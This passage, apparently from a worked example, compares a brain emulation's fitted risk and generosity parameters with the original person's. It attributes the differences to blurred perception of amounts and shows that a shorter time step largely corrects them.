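| Errors on riskless items that need a calculation | 10 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| Correct answers comparing 20 dots with 24 | 80% | 67% |
| α when the screen shows average payoffs | 0.94 (0.04) | 0.91 (0.04) |

The fitted parameters suggest an emulation that is more cautious, less generous and about half as reliable. The fall in α is three times its standard error. The 90% interval for θ is 0.42 to 0.64 of the person's value, entirely below the agreed limit of 0.67. The interval for the change in w is −0.20 to 0.02, which includes zero but also extends past the margin of 0.18, so the analyst can't yet call w steady.

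In the other tests, the emulation almost always takes $22 over $20, so it still wants money and is paying some attention. Its errors on the riskless items have tripled, and a new attitude to risk can't explain them because its tables show that it knew there was no risk. Carelessness probably doesn't explain them either, because it still makes 29 errors in 120 when the prizes are ten times larger.

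The dot comparisons point to increased blurring. The formula used for the earlier percentages shows that ν has risen from 0.15 to 0.29. If blurring explains all of the person's original caution, and has grown as much for written amounts as for dots, the model predicts that α will fall to 0.76 and w to 0.42. The fitted values are 0.77 and 0.40, so increased blurring alone could account for all three changes in the fitted parameters.

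When the screen shows average payoffs, the emulation's α is almost the same as the person's. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to 0.06, inside a margin of 0.15. The emulation might have taken the averages as a hint, so the engineers restart it from the first saved state with a time step half as long and repeat the tests. Errors on the riskless items fall to 13 of 120, and α rises to 0.89 without any averages on the screen. Accuracy and α recovered together, which is easier to explain if the coarse time step had blurred the amounts, though it could also have altered the emulation's attitude to risk directly.

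The evidence on generosity is weaker. A display stating how much the stranger gains for each dollar given up might remove the effect of blurring on w, but the person never saw one, so there is no baseline for comparison. The analyst writes:

> The emulation handles amounts of money about half as reliably as the person did, probably because its sense of quantity is less precise. A shorter time step largely corrects this. We found no good evidence that its attitude to risk has changed. It may have become less generous. Its estimated concern for a stranger is 0.40, against 0.49 for the person, and we can't rule out a fall of 0.20. The less precise sense of quantity could explain the whole difference. These conclusions assume that the emulation prefers more money to less and usually tries to choose what it wants. The emulation should not revise the person's will until we have repeated the money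 divisions with the shorter time step.
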